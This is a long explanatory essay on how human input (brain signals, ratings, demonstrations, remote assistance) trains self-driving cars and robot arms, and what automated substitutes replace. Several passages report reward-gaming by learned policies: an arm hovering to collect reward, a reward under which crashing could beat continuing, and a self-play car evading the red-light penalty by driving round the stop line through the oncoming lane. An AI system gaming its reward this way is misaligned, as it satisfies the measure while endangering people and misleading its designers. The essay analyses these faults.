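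Kim and colleagues blame the drop on noise in the brain signal, which made the arm overcautious. The formula is another possible explanation. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the arm receives 0.2 for every step in which it does nothing objectionable, so it can build up a large reward by hovering. It also had the fewest collisions at this setting.

A bigger problem is that nobody watched this arm. The signals came from a public dataset of twelve people who had observed a different robot. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), says that the program replayed these signals in a closely related experiment. A recording cannot react to what the arm does, and if the program picked recordings to suit the arm's behaviour, it had already evaluated that behaviour. The experiments show that a learner can cope with a signal as noisy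 as a real brain's, but the observer was in effect a simulated human.

### From a brain signal to a braking policy

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step process for developing a driving policy from live human reactions.

1. *Recording.* Participants in a virtual-reality simulator wore caps with 64 electrodes and followed a car that braked at unpredictable moments. An unexpected event typically produces a peak in brain voltage, called the P3, 300 to 500 milliseconds later. The team recruited 32 people and used the data of 20. The others got motion sickness or did not engage enough with the task.
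2. *Labelling.* A threshold of 1.7 microvolts divided the braking events into strong and weak responses, half of the training data in each group.
3. *Prediction.* A small network learned to predict from images of the road whether the response would be strong. It was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After this step nobody had to wear a cap.
4. *Reward.* At each moment the policy lost p(s), the predicted probability of a strong response to scene s. It also lost 100 for a collision and 1 for standing almost still, and earned a reward for keeping a good following distance.
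5. *Policy.* A reinforcement learner trained on this reward, controlling only the accelerator and brake. The team trained it five times from different random starts and tested it in a simulated town it had not trained in.

The driving score, which combines progress and penalties as in Shi and colleagues' study, runs from 0 to 100.

| Training method | Human input | Score, emergency braking | Score, left turn |
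|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based reward | Predicted brain responses | 79 | 57 |
| Preference ratings | 2,000 comparisons of clips | 66 | 49 |
| Imitation | Recorded driving | 55 | 29 |
| Human guidance in the training data | Human actions | 44 | 31 |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision limit | None | 35 | 32 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | None | 16 | 45 |

The policy beat plain reinforcement learning by 63 points in emergency braking, and five runs are probably enough to trust a gap that large. It beat preference ratings by only 13 points, and the scores varied by 31 and 39 points around their averages. If these figures are standard deviations, chance could easily produce such a lead. The same is true of the policy's 12-point lead over plain reinforcement learning in the left turn.

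Zhuang and colleagues object to preference ratings because the ratings take so long to collect, about ten hours in this case. But their own braking sessions took roughly 24 minutes per person, or eight hours for the 20 people, not counting the time to fit the caps or the 12 people whose data they dropped.

The table doesn't include a method with an equally frequent penalty that is not based on brain signals, such as a penalty for a short *time to collision* (the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which it is closing). The policy network already learned to estimate time to collision as a side task. Without this comparison, the improvement could come from having a warning before each crash, whatever its source.

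If a crash ends the drive, this reward could also make crashing score better than continuing, which is a familiar fault. Without discounting or the reward for distance, 120 steps at p = 0.9 subtract 108 points, while a collision subtracts only 100.

These signals came from drivers, and the P3 was much larger when they had to brake than when the computer braked for them. A passenger's brain may therefore give a weaker signal. In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 passengers in a simulator for 45 hours in total. Their program recognised danger with 85.0 per cent accuracy when it was trained and tested on the same passenger, but with only 64.9 per cent accuracy on passengers it had not been trained on, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They did not train a driving policy on the signal.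 *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) links blood flow in the brain to how well a program performs, and describes this work as a first step.

### The passenger who gasps at a correct stop

A child runs into the road, the car brakes hard and stops in time, and the passenger gasps. The gasp is a negative signal even though the car did the right thing.

How much this harms training depends on what the passenger gasped at. Suppose a gasp lowers the policy's score by 5 points, hitting the child lowers it by 100, and q is the chance of hitting the child without braking. If the passenger gasps at the braking, then braking scores −5 and driving on scores −100q, so the policy learns to brake only when q is above 5 per cent. At a one-in-thirty chance of hitting the child, it would drive on to avoid jolting the passenger. If the passenger gasps at the child, the gasp comes whether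 or not the car brakes. Braking then scores −5 and driving on scores −5 − 100q, so the policy learns to brake for any risk.

In the second case the signal is even useful, because it lowers the reward for the whole scene, so training favours slowing down earlier where children might run out. The brain-based reward of Zhuang and colleagues mostly works this way, because the network predicts the response from the scene without taking the car's action as an input.

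People probably react to both the car's motion and what is happening on the road. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a moving simulator and had them rate their comfort from 0 to 10 by turning a knob. Comfort fell during cornering and braking even when nobody was crossing, so people do react to the motion itself. A crossing pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort when the car drove dynamically but made no difference when it drove calmly.

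Accounting for context can partly correct the signal. A developer could estimate how strongly passengers usually react to a child in the road, whatever the car does, and subtract that from their reaction to this stop. If both are 0.9, the difference is zero and the car is not penalized for stopping. But the estimate requires examples in which the car did something other than stop, and only a simulator can supply those safely.

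A simpler method is for the car to ask the passenger a minute later whether the stop was right, and to use the answer in the training data instead of the gasp. The timing of the question matters, because in van Elburg and colleagues' experiment, comfort recovered once the car drove on, and some of the ratings turned positive. Passengers may also judge by the outcome. If the child stopped at the kerb, they may call the braking unnecessary, although it was right given the information available at the time. Showing them a replay that ends when the car brakes would help.

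Designers could also reward changes in comfort instead of its level, as in Ng, Harada and Russell's method for adding hints to a reward. If a scare lowers a passenger's comfort from 6 to 2, the car loses 4 points, then regains them when comfort returns to 6. With no discounting, neither the scare nor anything else the passenger felt has a lasting effect on which policy is best. The method can therefore speed up learning, but it won't make the finished car drive more gently.

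### Whether a face shows what a person feels

In a 2019 review of about a thousand studies of facial expressions, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors concluded that people often don't scowl when they are angry, and often scowl when they are not. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The endless human–machine monitoring loop of human bodies, minds and hearts* quotes their judgment that efforts to read inner states from facial movements without context are "at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity". Yet the essay counts 47 patents for registering people's psychological states in vehicles.

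Van Elburg and colleagues' results fit the objection well. Their software could analyse the faces of 24 participants, and 15 of these showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Of the other nine, the software classified eight as happy and four as surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression. The participants knew the ride was simulated, and real danger might have produced clearer expressions. However, the same people did report discomfort with the knob.

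One reply is that faces carry information even if no expression stands for exactly one emotion. In 2021, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues analysed six million online videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. However, a pattern across millions of videos is weak evidence of what one passenger feels at a given moment.

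Cui and colleagues have a better answer for training purposes. Their network learns which facial movements accompany gains and losses when the viewers' own money is at stake, without labelling emotions, so smiles of frustration do no harm if its training data include enough of them. Cui and colleagues accept that the meaning of an expression varies with the person and the context, and expect that training on individual users would help. But the method needs a visible reaction, so for the 15 people in the simulator whose faces stayed blank, a facial reward would be the same for a frightening ride as for a pleasant one.

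Other signals may work better. A model that van Elburg and colleagues trained on skin conductance and the vehicle's motion predicted the comfort ratings well. But skin conductance also rises with workload and motion sickness, and some of the model's accuracy may come from the motion data, which can be recorded without a passenger.

### Ratings of comfort and driving style

Asking people what they prefer avoids having to infer it from their emotional signals. The preference ratings in Zhuang and colleagues' table came from three people, who watched pairs of two-second clips and chose the left one, the right one or "cannot tell". A reward model learned to score the preferred clips higher, and the policy trained on those scores. This raised the emergency-braking score from 16 to 66, which is good evidence that a few raters can improve a policy. That score measures safe progress, though, so it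 does not show whether anyone would have found the ride more comfortable.

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a project with the carmaker Li Auto, describes a way to adjust a model's driving style. Annotators picked out recorded clips of a particular style, such as aggressive driving. The model then generated several paths for each clip and received more reward for paths closer to the one the human driver had taken. An imitation term kept the model from forgetting how to drive in general. Li and colleagues report that the generated paths became more aggressive but still met basic planning constraints.

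The human judgement here is deciding which clips count as aggressive. The reward is then the distance to a recorded path, so the model copies the style without any information about how it feels to ride in the car or cycle next to it.

Passengers can also tune a car's driving style for themselves. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) describes a planner that adjusts the weights in its cost function according to which rides the passenger prefers. In a simulation experiment, starting from a model of real human driving made the search for weights faster and the trial rides more pleasant.

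*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses simulated passengers whose preferences are defined by formulas, so researchers can check whether such a method learns the right weights. "Alice" responds only to speed, and the program gave speed between 87 and 98 per cent of the weight. For "Bob", the learned weights did not match his formula, because acceleration also affects motion sickness and different combinations of weights explain the same choices equally well. A car using the wrong weights could therefore satisfy Bob on familiar roads but misjudge him on a road where acceleration and motion sickness are no longer correlated.

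A comfort rating is also more useful when the rater has felt the car's motion rather than only watched it. The trained raters who scored driving paths for Xu and colleagues' *WOD-E2E* worked from camera images and a map on a screen, so they could judge whether a path was sensible but could not feel the braking. Participants in *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset on trust and comfort, sat in a mock-up car and pressed a lever harder as their discomfort grew, but the simulator did not move either. Van Elburg and colleagues' moving platform comes closer to a real ride.

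### People who read other people

In the studies so far, most human contributors reacted or stated a preference. Labelling other people's intentions is closer to emotional intelligence because contributors must perceive and understand someone else.

In 2019, Rasouli, Kotseruba, Kunic and Tsotsos published the PIE dataset, for which people watched video of pedestrians near a road in Toronto and judged whether each one wanted to cross. A model learned to predict these judgements with 79 per cent accuracy, and adding its estimates to the pedestrians' observed movement improved predictions of where they would walk.

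Recordings supply a similar label without human annotators, since the video eventually shows whether the pedestrian crossed. But the two labels can differ. Someone who wants to cross but waits because the car isn't slowing down is labelled "did not cross", and a policy trained on that label may learn that such people can be ignored. A human annotator sees that the person is waiting for a chance to cross, and more recorded driving would not replace that judgement by itself.

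It is unclear whether judging that a pedestrian wants to cross takes emotional intelligence. An annotator could do it by attending to posture, gaze and traffic, without considering what the pedestrian feels. The same is true of interpreting a police officer's hand signals, which robotaxis have misread. A label such as "frightened by the car" would be a clearer example of emotional judgement.

Cui and colleagues came closest to using emotional skill directly. Before they built their network, six of them watched the viewers' faces next to a disguised version of the taxi game and tried to rank the three objects by value. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, −1 is a reversed one and 0 is the average for guessing, they averaged 0.21. Only the best scorer, at 0.57, was clearly above chance, and the worst scored −0.18.

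The team then marked smiles, pouts, eye-rolls and four other gestures in the videos, noted whether each looked positive, negative or neutral, and trained the network to predict these annotations as well as the rewards. The network did better than guessing even without this extra task, but its errors were smallest with it. Here the training did use people's ability to read faces, though in a game with only three kinds of object.

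The spread among the six readers suggests an experiment that none of these studies ran: training one network on the best reader's annotations and another on the worst reader's, then comparing the policies. Zhuang and colleagues gave their participants a skill questionnaire, but it covered only driving skill.

### Emotional-intelligence tests of language models

A program might also be able to read people. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. In a typical question, the test-taker reads about a situation at work or among friends and has to judge what the person in it feels or which response would help most. The models averaged 81 per cent correct, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the tests' original validation studies. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions, which were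 about as difficult for human participants as the originals.

The models did worse when they had to perceive emotions for themselves. On EmoBench-M, a 2025 benchmark with video and sound, models scored well below people. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested in both studies, so the gap may have narrowed.

A high score on the written tests would still not show skill in traffic, because whoever wrote the questions has already picked out the relevant facts and put them into words. Next to the stopped van, the relevant fact may be a half-second glance from a cyclist 30 metres away, among parked cars and reflections, and the system has no list of answers to choose from. It also has to interpret the glance and choose a speed and distance before the cyclist moves. A fairer test would show a model the video up to that glance, have it control the car, and measure how much room the cyclist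 gets and how safe he says he felt.

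## What human input can replace and what can replace it

Programs have already replaced people in some training roles, such as supervising a driving policy and writing reward functions. How far this can go depends on whether people were contributing information or authority.

Human input is *information* if the same content from any other source would serve equally well, and *authority* if it matters who gave it, as when someone chooses the system's goal, accepts a risk on other people's behalf or answers for harm.

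### One label from two sources

A car's map might have the label "yield here" where a side road joins a busier street. A driver who knows the junction may have added it because cars come round the bend fast and people usually wait. Or it may come from the city's traffic authority, which put up a sign.

The two labels look identical in the training data, so the algorithm learns the same thing from both, but an engineer should change them for different reasons. The driver's label is a report that could be wrong. If recordings of ten thousand cars show that hardly anyone waits there and nothing bad happens, the engineer should delete the label. Those recordings could also have supplied the label in the first place. But if hardly anyone waits at the authority's sign, most drivers are breaking the rule, and the rule still applies. A program can read the sign and pass the rule on, but it can't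 create the rule, even if it correctly predicts what the authority would decide.

An experiment in Estonia comes close to testing this label. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies by self-play on a map of the city of Tartu. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, where a line on the map required the car on the side road to yield. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of encounters the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one of the 63.

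So the cars didn't need the label to avoid a crash, at least when both ran copies of the same policy. It also had no effect as a right-of-way rule, because the reward function didn't refer to it. A human driver on the main road, however, would expect to go first.

Adding the rule to the reward is hard because it requires a way to tell whether a car yielded. Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general algorithm for this, and they suggest learning it from human driving. Even if the authority makes the rule, the policy may need recordings of ordinary drivers to learn what counts as following it.

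### Driving without human examples

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the most impressive replacement of human information so far. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and one policy controls every road user. Each road user has its own size, destination and reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. The policy receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to handle drivers whose intentions are hidden from it.

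One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years' worth, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimates that training costs less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the whole run under $8,000. The training algorithm discards about 80 per cent of this experience, the moments that turned out much as the critic had predicted, and learns from the rest.

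The team tested the policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them.

| Benchmark | Test scenes | Self-play policy | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Long routes with hand-designed hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Short scenes from recorded traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Short scenes from recorded traffic | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

The result is more striking because engineers had built or trained each of the earlier systems for its own benchmark. (The CARLA figures average three sets of routes, and the Waymax score uses the team's own formula.) But the policy received other vehicles' positions as data and never had to find them in a camera image. In the scenes from recorded traffic, a simple formula controlled the speed of the other cars, so the benchmarks did not test how human drivers would react to the policy.

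The policy also averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, but every other car in that test ran the same policy with its weights set for safety. The figure therefore mainly shows that the policy drives safely among cars that run the same policy.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used no human driving data, but they made many choices. The reward has nine terms, and the maps are variants of eight synthetic ones. Because the team wanted a defensive driver, up to 5 per cent of the road users occasionally fail to notice other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. Staff also watched videos of crashes to find those caused by simulator errors, and trained many policies during development, which the $8,000 does not include.

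One of their choices shows how much expertise a simulator can contain. The traffic lights never stay red for more than ten seconds, because the policy discounts future rewards by 0.1 per cent for every 0.3-second step. A car might have four waypoints just beyond a red light, each worth 1 point, and face a penalty of 1 point for running the light. A ten-second wait lowers the value of the waypoints by about 3 per cent, or 0.13 points, which is less than the penalty, so the car does better to wait. A two-minute wait would lower it by 33 per cent, or 1.3 points, and the car would do better to run the light. The team reports that policies trained on short lights also wait at the longer ones in the benchmarks.

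That choice supplied information that a program might have found by trial and error, but more simulated driving cannot show whether the weights are right. In the safety setting, the penalty is 1 point for running a red light, and 3 points plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second for a crash. A crash at 10 metres per second therefore counts as much as running four red lights. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, but a company that used these weights on the road would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone at the junction.

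Sisask and colleagues tried the same general approach, but their Transformer policy scored between 17 and 29 on the three sets of CARLA routes, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow's. Their network was about a tenth of the size and trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500, which may explain much of the gap. But some failures came from the reward, which penalised running a red light only if the car touched the stop line. In about 16 per cent of the 110 violations the team inspected, the car had driven round the line through the oncoming lane.

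Other teams are removing some of Gigaflow's simplifications, which, according to *TerraZero* (2026), include synthetic maps and road users that all move in the same way. In *SHRED* (2026), cars, pedestrians and cyclists each have their own dynamics and rewards. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city through self-play on its map, without any recordings from that city.

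### What a little human driving adds

Self-play can't discover which of several workable conventions people follow. For example, copies of a driving policy do equally well whether they all keep left or all keep right. Gigaflow's reward addresses this by favouring driving in the lane's direction. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler reward (+1 for arriving, −1 for a collision or leaving the road) and adds some recorded human driving.

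They first trained an imitation policy τ on the recordings and froze it. Then they trained a new policy π by self-play, minimising

self-play loss + λ · E[KL(τ ‖ π)]

The KL term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the imitation policy's in the scenes that the new policy reaches. In a scene with one alternative to braking, where the imitation policy would brake 80 per cent of the time, the term is zero if the new policy would do the same and about 1.36 if it would brake only 10 per cent of the time.

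With 30 minutes of recordings, the policy caused collisions with replayed human traffic in 0.7 per cent of test scenes, down from 2.1 per cent. An imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes. Using 30 hours of recordings did not reduce the policy's collisions further. However, the policy left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes instead of 0.6, and the share of drives it completed without any such failure hardly changed (96.8 per cent against 96.7). The replayed road users could not react to the car.

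These results suggest that humans contribute a small but real amount of information, in the form of conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues took their examples from the paths of the self-driving test cars that recorded the scenes, so a program rather than a person may have driven some of them.

### A program that decides when to help

Self-play depends on a fast and fairly accurate simulator. Robots that fold towels or plug in cables often learn on real hardware instead, while an operator watches and takes over when needed. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the operator's job to a second learning program.

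This program, the intervention agent, chooses among three ways of controlling the robot arm:

- the policy in training;
- *trajectory correction*, which steers the arm back towards a path from a successful demonstration;
- *CodePolicy*, a task-specific plan made of simple steps such as moving, gripping and holding, which relies on estimates of where the objects are.

The agent learns a value for each option in each situation and picks the available option with the highest value. Its reward is the task reward minus penalties for using either form of help and for taking a long time. As the policy improves, help is less often worth the penalty, so the agent returns control to the policy. When the arm closed its gripper without grasping anything, CodePolicy reopened the gripper, lined it up again and retried, whereas an earlier automated method moved the empty gripper along the demonstrated path.

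An agent that found CodePolicy reliable early on might never try the policy again. UniIntervene++ therefore sets aside periods in which the policy must work alone. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it, and after several passes the periods get longer. UniIntervene++ also adds the steps that the helpers control to the policy's training data.

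Lin and colleagues compared the method with three others on five tasks.

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |
| UniIntervene (helpers learned beforehand) | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| HIL-SERL (operator corrects) | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL (one demonstration) | 73.67% | 14.29% |

The six-point lead is 18 more successes in 300 attempts. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 30, and that estimate leaves out how much the results would vary if the policies were retrained. The reduction in human control is far too large to be due to chance.

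However, the robot still received help in 56 per cent of the training steps, counting the automated helpers, which is about the same share as the operator took under HIL-SERL. In tests on two of the tasks, the success rate fell to zero without CodePolicy and to about 50 per cent without trajectory correction. The robot still needs knowledge of the task, but it gets it from a plan and some demonstrations instead of hours of supervision. Human corrections of robot arms can be mediocre, so this may well be a better use of people's time.

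A person can still override everything. Lin and colleagues report that overrides happened mostly early in training, when the policy was likely to do something unsafe. A force sensor could probably handle much of this, but somebody would still have to choose its limit and be responsible for it if a colleague got hurt.

### Ratings and labels from programs

*SPACeR* (2025) describes a way to automate ratings of how human-like a driving policy's actions are. A large model trained on recorded traffic rates each action, and the rating forms part of the policy's reward during self-play. The paper reports performance competitive with the best imitation methods. The RDA and Gran Turismo studies of reward design also used models to judge behaviour.

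A model that rates how human-like a behaviour is can replace human input about what people do, but someone still has to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable. If most recorded drivers pass cyclists too closely, the model will give high ratings to passing too closely, and a person will have to identify this as a problem.

Automatic labelling is more advanced. Software labelled the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in the recordings behind the nuPlan and Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed their policy's collisions in both and found many labelling faults. Nine of the 15 collisions in nuPlan were unavoidable because of sensor noise or an invalid starting position, such as another vehicle appearing inside the one the policy was driving. In Waymax, 41.7 per cent of the 187 collisions had already begun when the scene started. In 2026, Sisask and colleagues found the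 same kind of fault in 20 per cent of the 56 failures they examined.

When the Waymax simulator replays recorded driving, it registers collisions by the human drivers in 0.61 per cent of scenes, and most of those crashes presumably never happened. A training algorithm that penalised them would teach the policy to avoid good driving. People found these faults in the labels by watching videos, which is slow but worth doing for a sample.

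### What better teaching cannot supply

Human input can't make up for poor sensing. A good teacher can teach a car to slow down near parked vans, but can't tell it which van has a child behind it. The perception software on the Tartu team's car does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so the policy can follow a rule about pedestrians only by using clues such as size and speed to identify them.

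*Reaction speed* also limits what a human supervisor can demonstrate. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 12 metres in less than 0.9 seconds. If a sofa lands 12 metres ahead, a supervisor who needs a second to react cannot swerve in time, so the policy has no successful swerve to copy. In its long test, the Gigaflow policy made 15 decisions a second.

Insight does not compensate for inconsistent labels either. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and the team treated them all as yield signs because those are more common in the city. On the CARLA routes, the policy often drove past stop signs without stopping. In 62 per cent of the 117 violations the team watched, there was no other vehicle to yield to, so the policy was behaving correctly for a yield sign. Even a wiser labeller would have had to restore the difference between the two signs to correct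 this.

*Exposure to rare events* is the hardest of these to replace. People can invent a sofa on the road, but they cannot work out from imagination how often a car will kill someone. RAND, an American research organisation, asked in 2016 whether test driving could settle that question. If a car is involved in r fatalities per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is about exp(−r · n). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, the fatality-free distance must be so long that a car with rate r would have had only a 5 per cent chance of managing it:

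exp(−r · n) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / r

For a rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, roughly that of American drivers at the time, the required distance n is about 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from RAND's study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. After one fatality, the required total rises to about 435 million miles. Even a car ten times as safe as the benchmark has about a one-in-four chance of a fatality within the first 275 million miles.

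The formula does not include how the car learned. Wise trainers may make the car more likely to pass the test, but they do not shorten it. A single Gigaflow run covers more than three times the test distance, though only among simulated cars.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers by a given margin can take longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement, but criticises the estimate for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism does not affect the zero-fatality calculation above.

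Waymo reports over 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance in the calculation, but the test also requires that there were no fatalities. The rate of 1.09 covers all kinds of road, whereas Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, a limitation that analysts raise in Quartz (2026). Less severe crashes give much firmer evidence because there are more of them. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 crashes against a benchmark of about 1,026.

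In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, a safety researcher objects to RAND's reasoning. The researcher argues that nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to those reasons. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that reviews and track tests justify 90 per cent confidence that a car is ten times as safe as the benchmark, with a 10 per cent chance that it is half as safe. About 36 million fatality-free miles would then raise the confidence to 95 per cent. The objection is fair, and it means that expert judgement can help shorten the test. But the initial 90 per cent confidence needs evidence beyond the trainers' good opinion of their own work.

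### Whether authority makes a system more effective

One could accept all this and still argue that authority is irrelevant to training, because it belongs to governance and doesn't make a car drive better. Parliaments and regulators decide what cars may do, and courts decide who pays.

Nobody can say how effective a car is until someone has set its goal. In the CARLA benchmark, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan benchmark has no penalty for running a red light, but it lowers the score for hard braking and raises it for progress, so running the light can improve the score. The same drive can therefore score poorly on one benchmark and well on the other. About 84 per cent of the Tartu policy's red-light violations came from a similar disagreement over whether a car commits an offence if the light turns red after it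 has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. The team could not decide which definition to use by collecting more data.

Natarajan and colleagues similarly argue that automation works best where the task is well defined. They give dense city traffic as an example of a task to leave to human drivers, with software assisting, but Waymo's cars now handle it without a driver. Programs can evidently take over a difficult task once its goal is clear enough.

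The reply is right about goals, but it does not fully support the original argument. Once the goal is set, the car performs equally well no matter who set it. Liability may improve safety indirectly, since a company that has to pay for crashes has a reason to test more. But a parliament can set a speed limit without labelling images. The need for authority is therefore no reason to hire more annotators or supervisors, whose input is justified only by the information it provides.

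The table lists the main human contributions with the best substitute now available for each.

| Human contribution | Best present substitute | What the substitute leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | Self-play | Local conventions, unless recordings or reward terms supply them |
| Takeovers during training | A learned intervention agent | The plans and demonstrations it relies on, and the emergency override |
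| Preference ratings | Ratings from a trained model | Whether the habits it learned are good ones |
| Labels for objects and events | Automatic labelling, or exact records from a simulator | Checks for faulty labels, and what people on the road intend |
| Reward functions | Language models that write and revise them | The definition of success |
| Curricula and test scenes | Automatic curricula and adversarial search | Kinds of event that nobody put in the scene description |
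| Signals of comfort and fear | A network that predicts reactions from the road scene | How a particular passenger feels, and why |
| Moral preferences about crashes | Answers from language models | The right to turn a preference into a rule |
| Setting goals, accepting risk for others, answering for harm | None | – |

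## Human help after deployment

Driverless cars still get help from people after training. When a car's software can't interpret a scene, it can send a request for advice to a worker in an office, sometimes on another continent. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they organise this remote assistance, and their replies are probably the fullest public account of the practice.

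### From question to answer

Suppose a self-driving car is behind a delivery van, and its software can't tell whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic. The car stops and sends its camera views with a question, and the company's system passes both to an available worker trained for that kind of request. The worker answers yes or no, or suggests a path around the van. The car's software compares the advice with what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. The company logs the exchange and may later add it to the training data.

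Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the workers who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's assistants have briefer contact with its cars, according to the company's own letter to Markey. Each handles one request, usually in seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next, rather than following a particular car. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

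Waymo's cars sometimes request human help even when the software could proceed confidently without it. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker answers.

In *remote driving*, by contrast, the distant person steers and brakes over the network, so delay matters a great deal. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the driver and the command takes as long to return, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 7 metres before it can respond to what the driver saw, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. A remote assistant can take five seconds to answer a question without such a risk, if the car can wait safely.

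A *safety driver* sits in the car, watches the road the whole time and takes over when necessary, much as the supervisors in Wu and colleagues' simulator did during training.

### What the companies disclose

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. Half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. A team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions, police and other complex events.

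The ratio limits how much help the cars can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars made over 400,000 trips a week, so each trip got at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time on average. If the assistants were busy every minute and each request took 20 seconds, that would be about five requests per trip. If they were busy a tenth of the time, it would be about one request for every two trips. The staffing figures therefore don't show whether the cars seldom need help or need it several times per trip.

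Only the companies could say more precisely how often their staff intervene, and all seven declined to, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret. It says that requests per mile have fallen materially, but gives neither the earlier rate nor the current one. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objects that the figures aren't comparable between companies. That is true as long as each company defines a request differently, but a company could publish its definition along with its figure.

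In 2021, an anonymous former Waymo operator said he had to intervene around 30 times a day. Senator Edward J. Markey's office contrasts this with the 21 disengagements Waymo reported for over 600,000 miles in 2020. The operator's figure is dated and comes from one person, and the two figures may count different things.

The senator's staff also compared the one-way delay between vehicle and worker.

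| Company | Typical delay | Worst case | Can remote staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | No figure | Only at 2 mph, to get a stopped car off a fast road |
| Tesla | No figure | No figure | Yes, up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | No figure | No |
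| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure | No |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 ms | No |
| Aurora | No figure | No figure | No |

The longer delay from the Philippines would be a safety risk for remote driving, but an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to advice that already takes several seconds to arrive. Markey's report nonetheless treats the delay as a safety risk. Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph tool, which moves the car forward at fixed steering angles, outside training.

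Tesla gives its staff more control. According to its letter to Markey, a remote operator who has exhausted every other option may briefly drive the car, so that nobody has to wait for a field worker or the emergency services to move it. This applies to its service in Austin, Texas, which Tesla describes as fully autonomous. In the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Tesla's (2026) filing with California's transport regulator, a human driver sits in every car and supervises its driver-assistance software. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that this exempts Tesla from the state's rules for autonomous fleets. Companies such as Waymo and Zoox must report every case in which a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote intervention. These reports are the closest thing to a public record of how much help the cars need,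 but Waymo claims confidentiality for its own.

The companies disclose even less about training. Motional comes closest to describing the full cycle. It says paths a worker has reviewed can become "high-confidence training data" and reduce the need for help. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026. Because these are shares of all interactions, they don't show how far requests fell overall. Motional also credits better lane changes and obstacle avoidance for the shift, but doesn't say how much of that improvement came from workers' answers.

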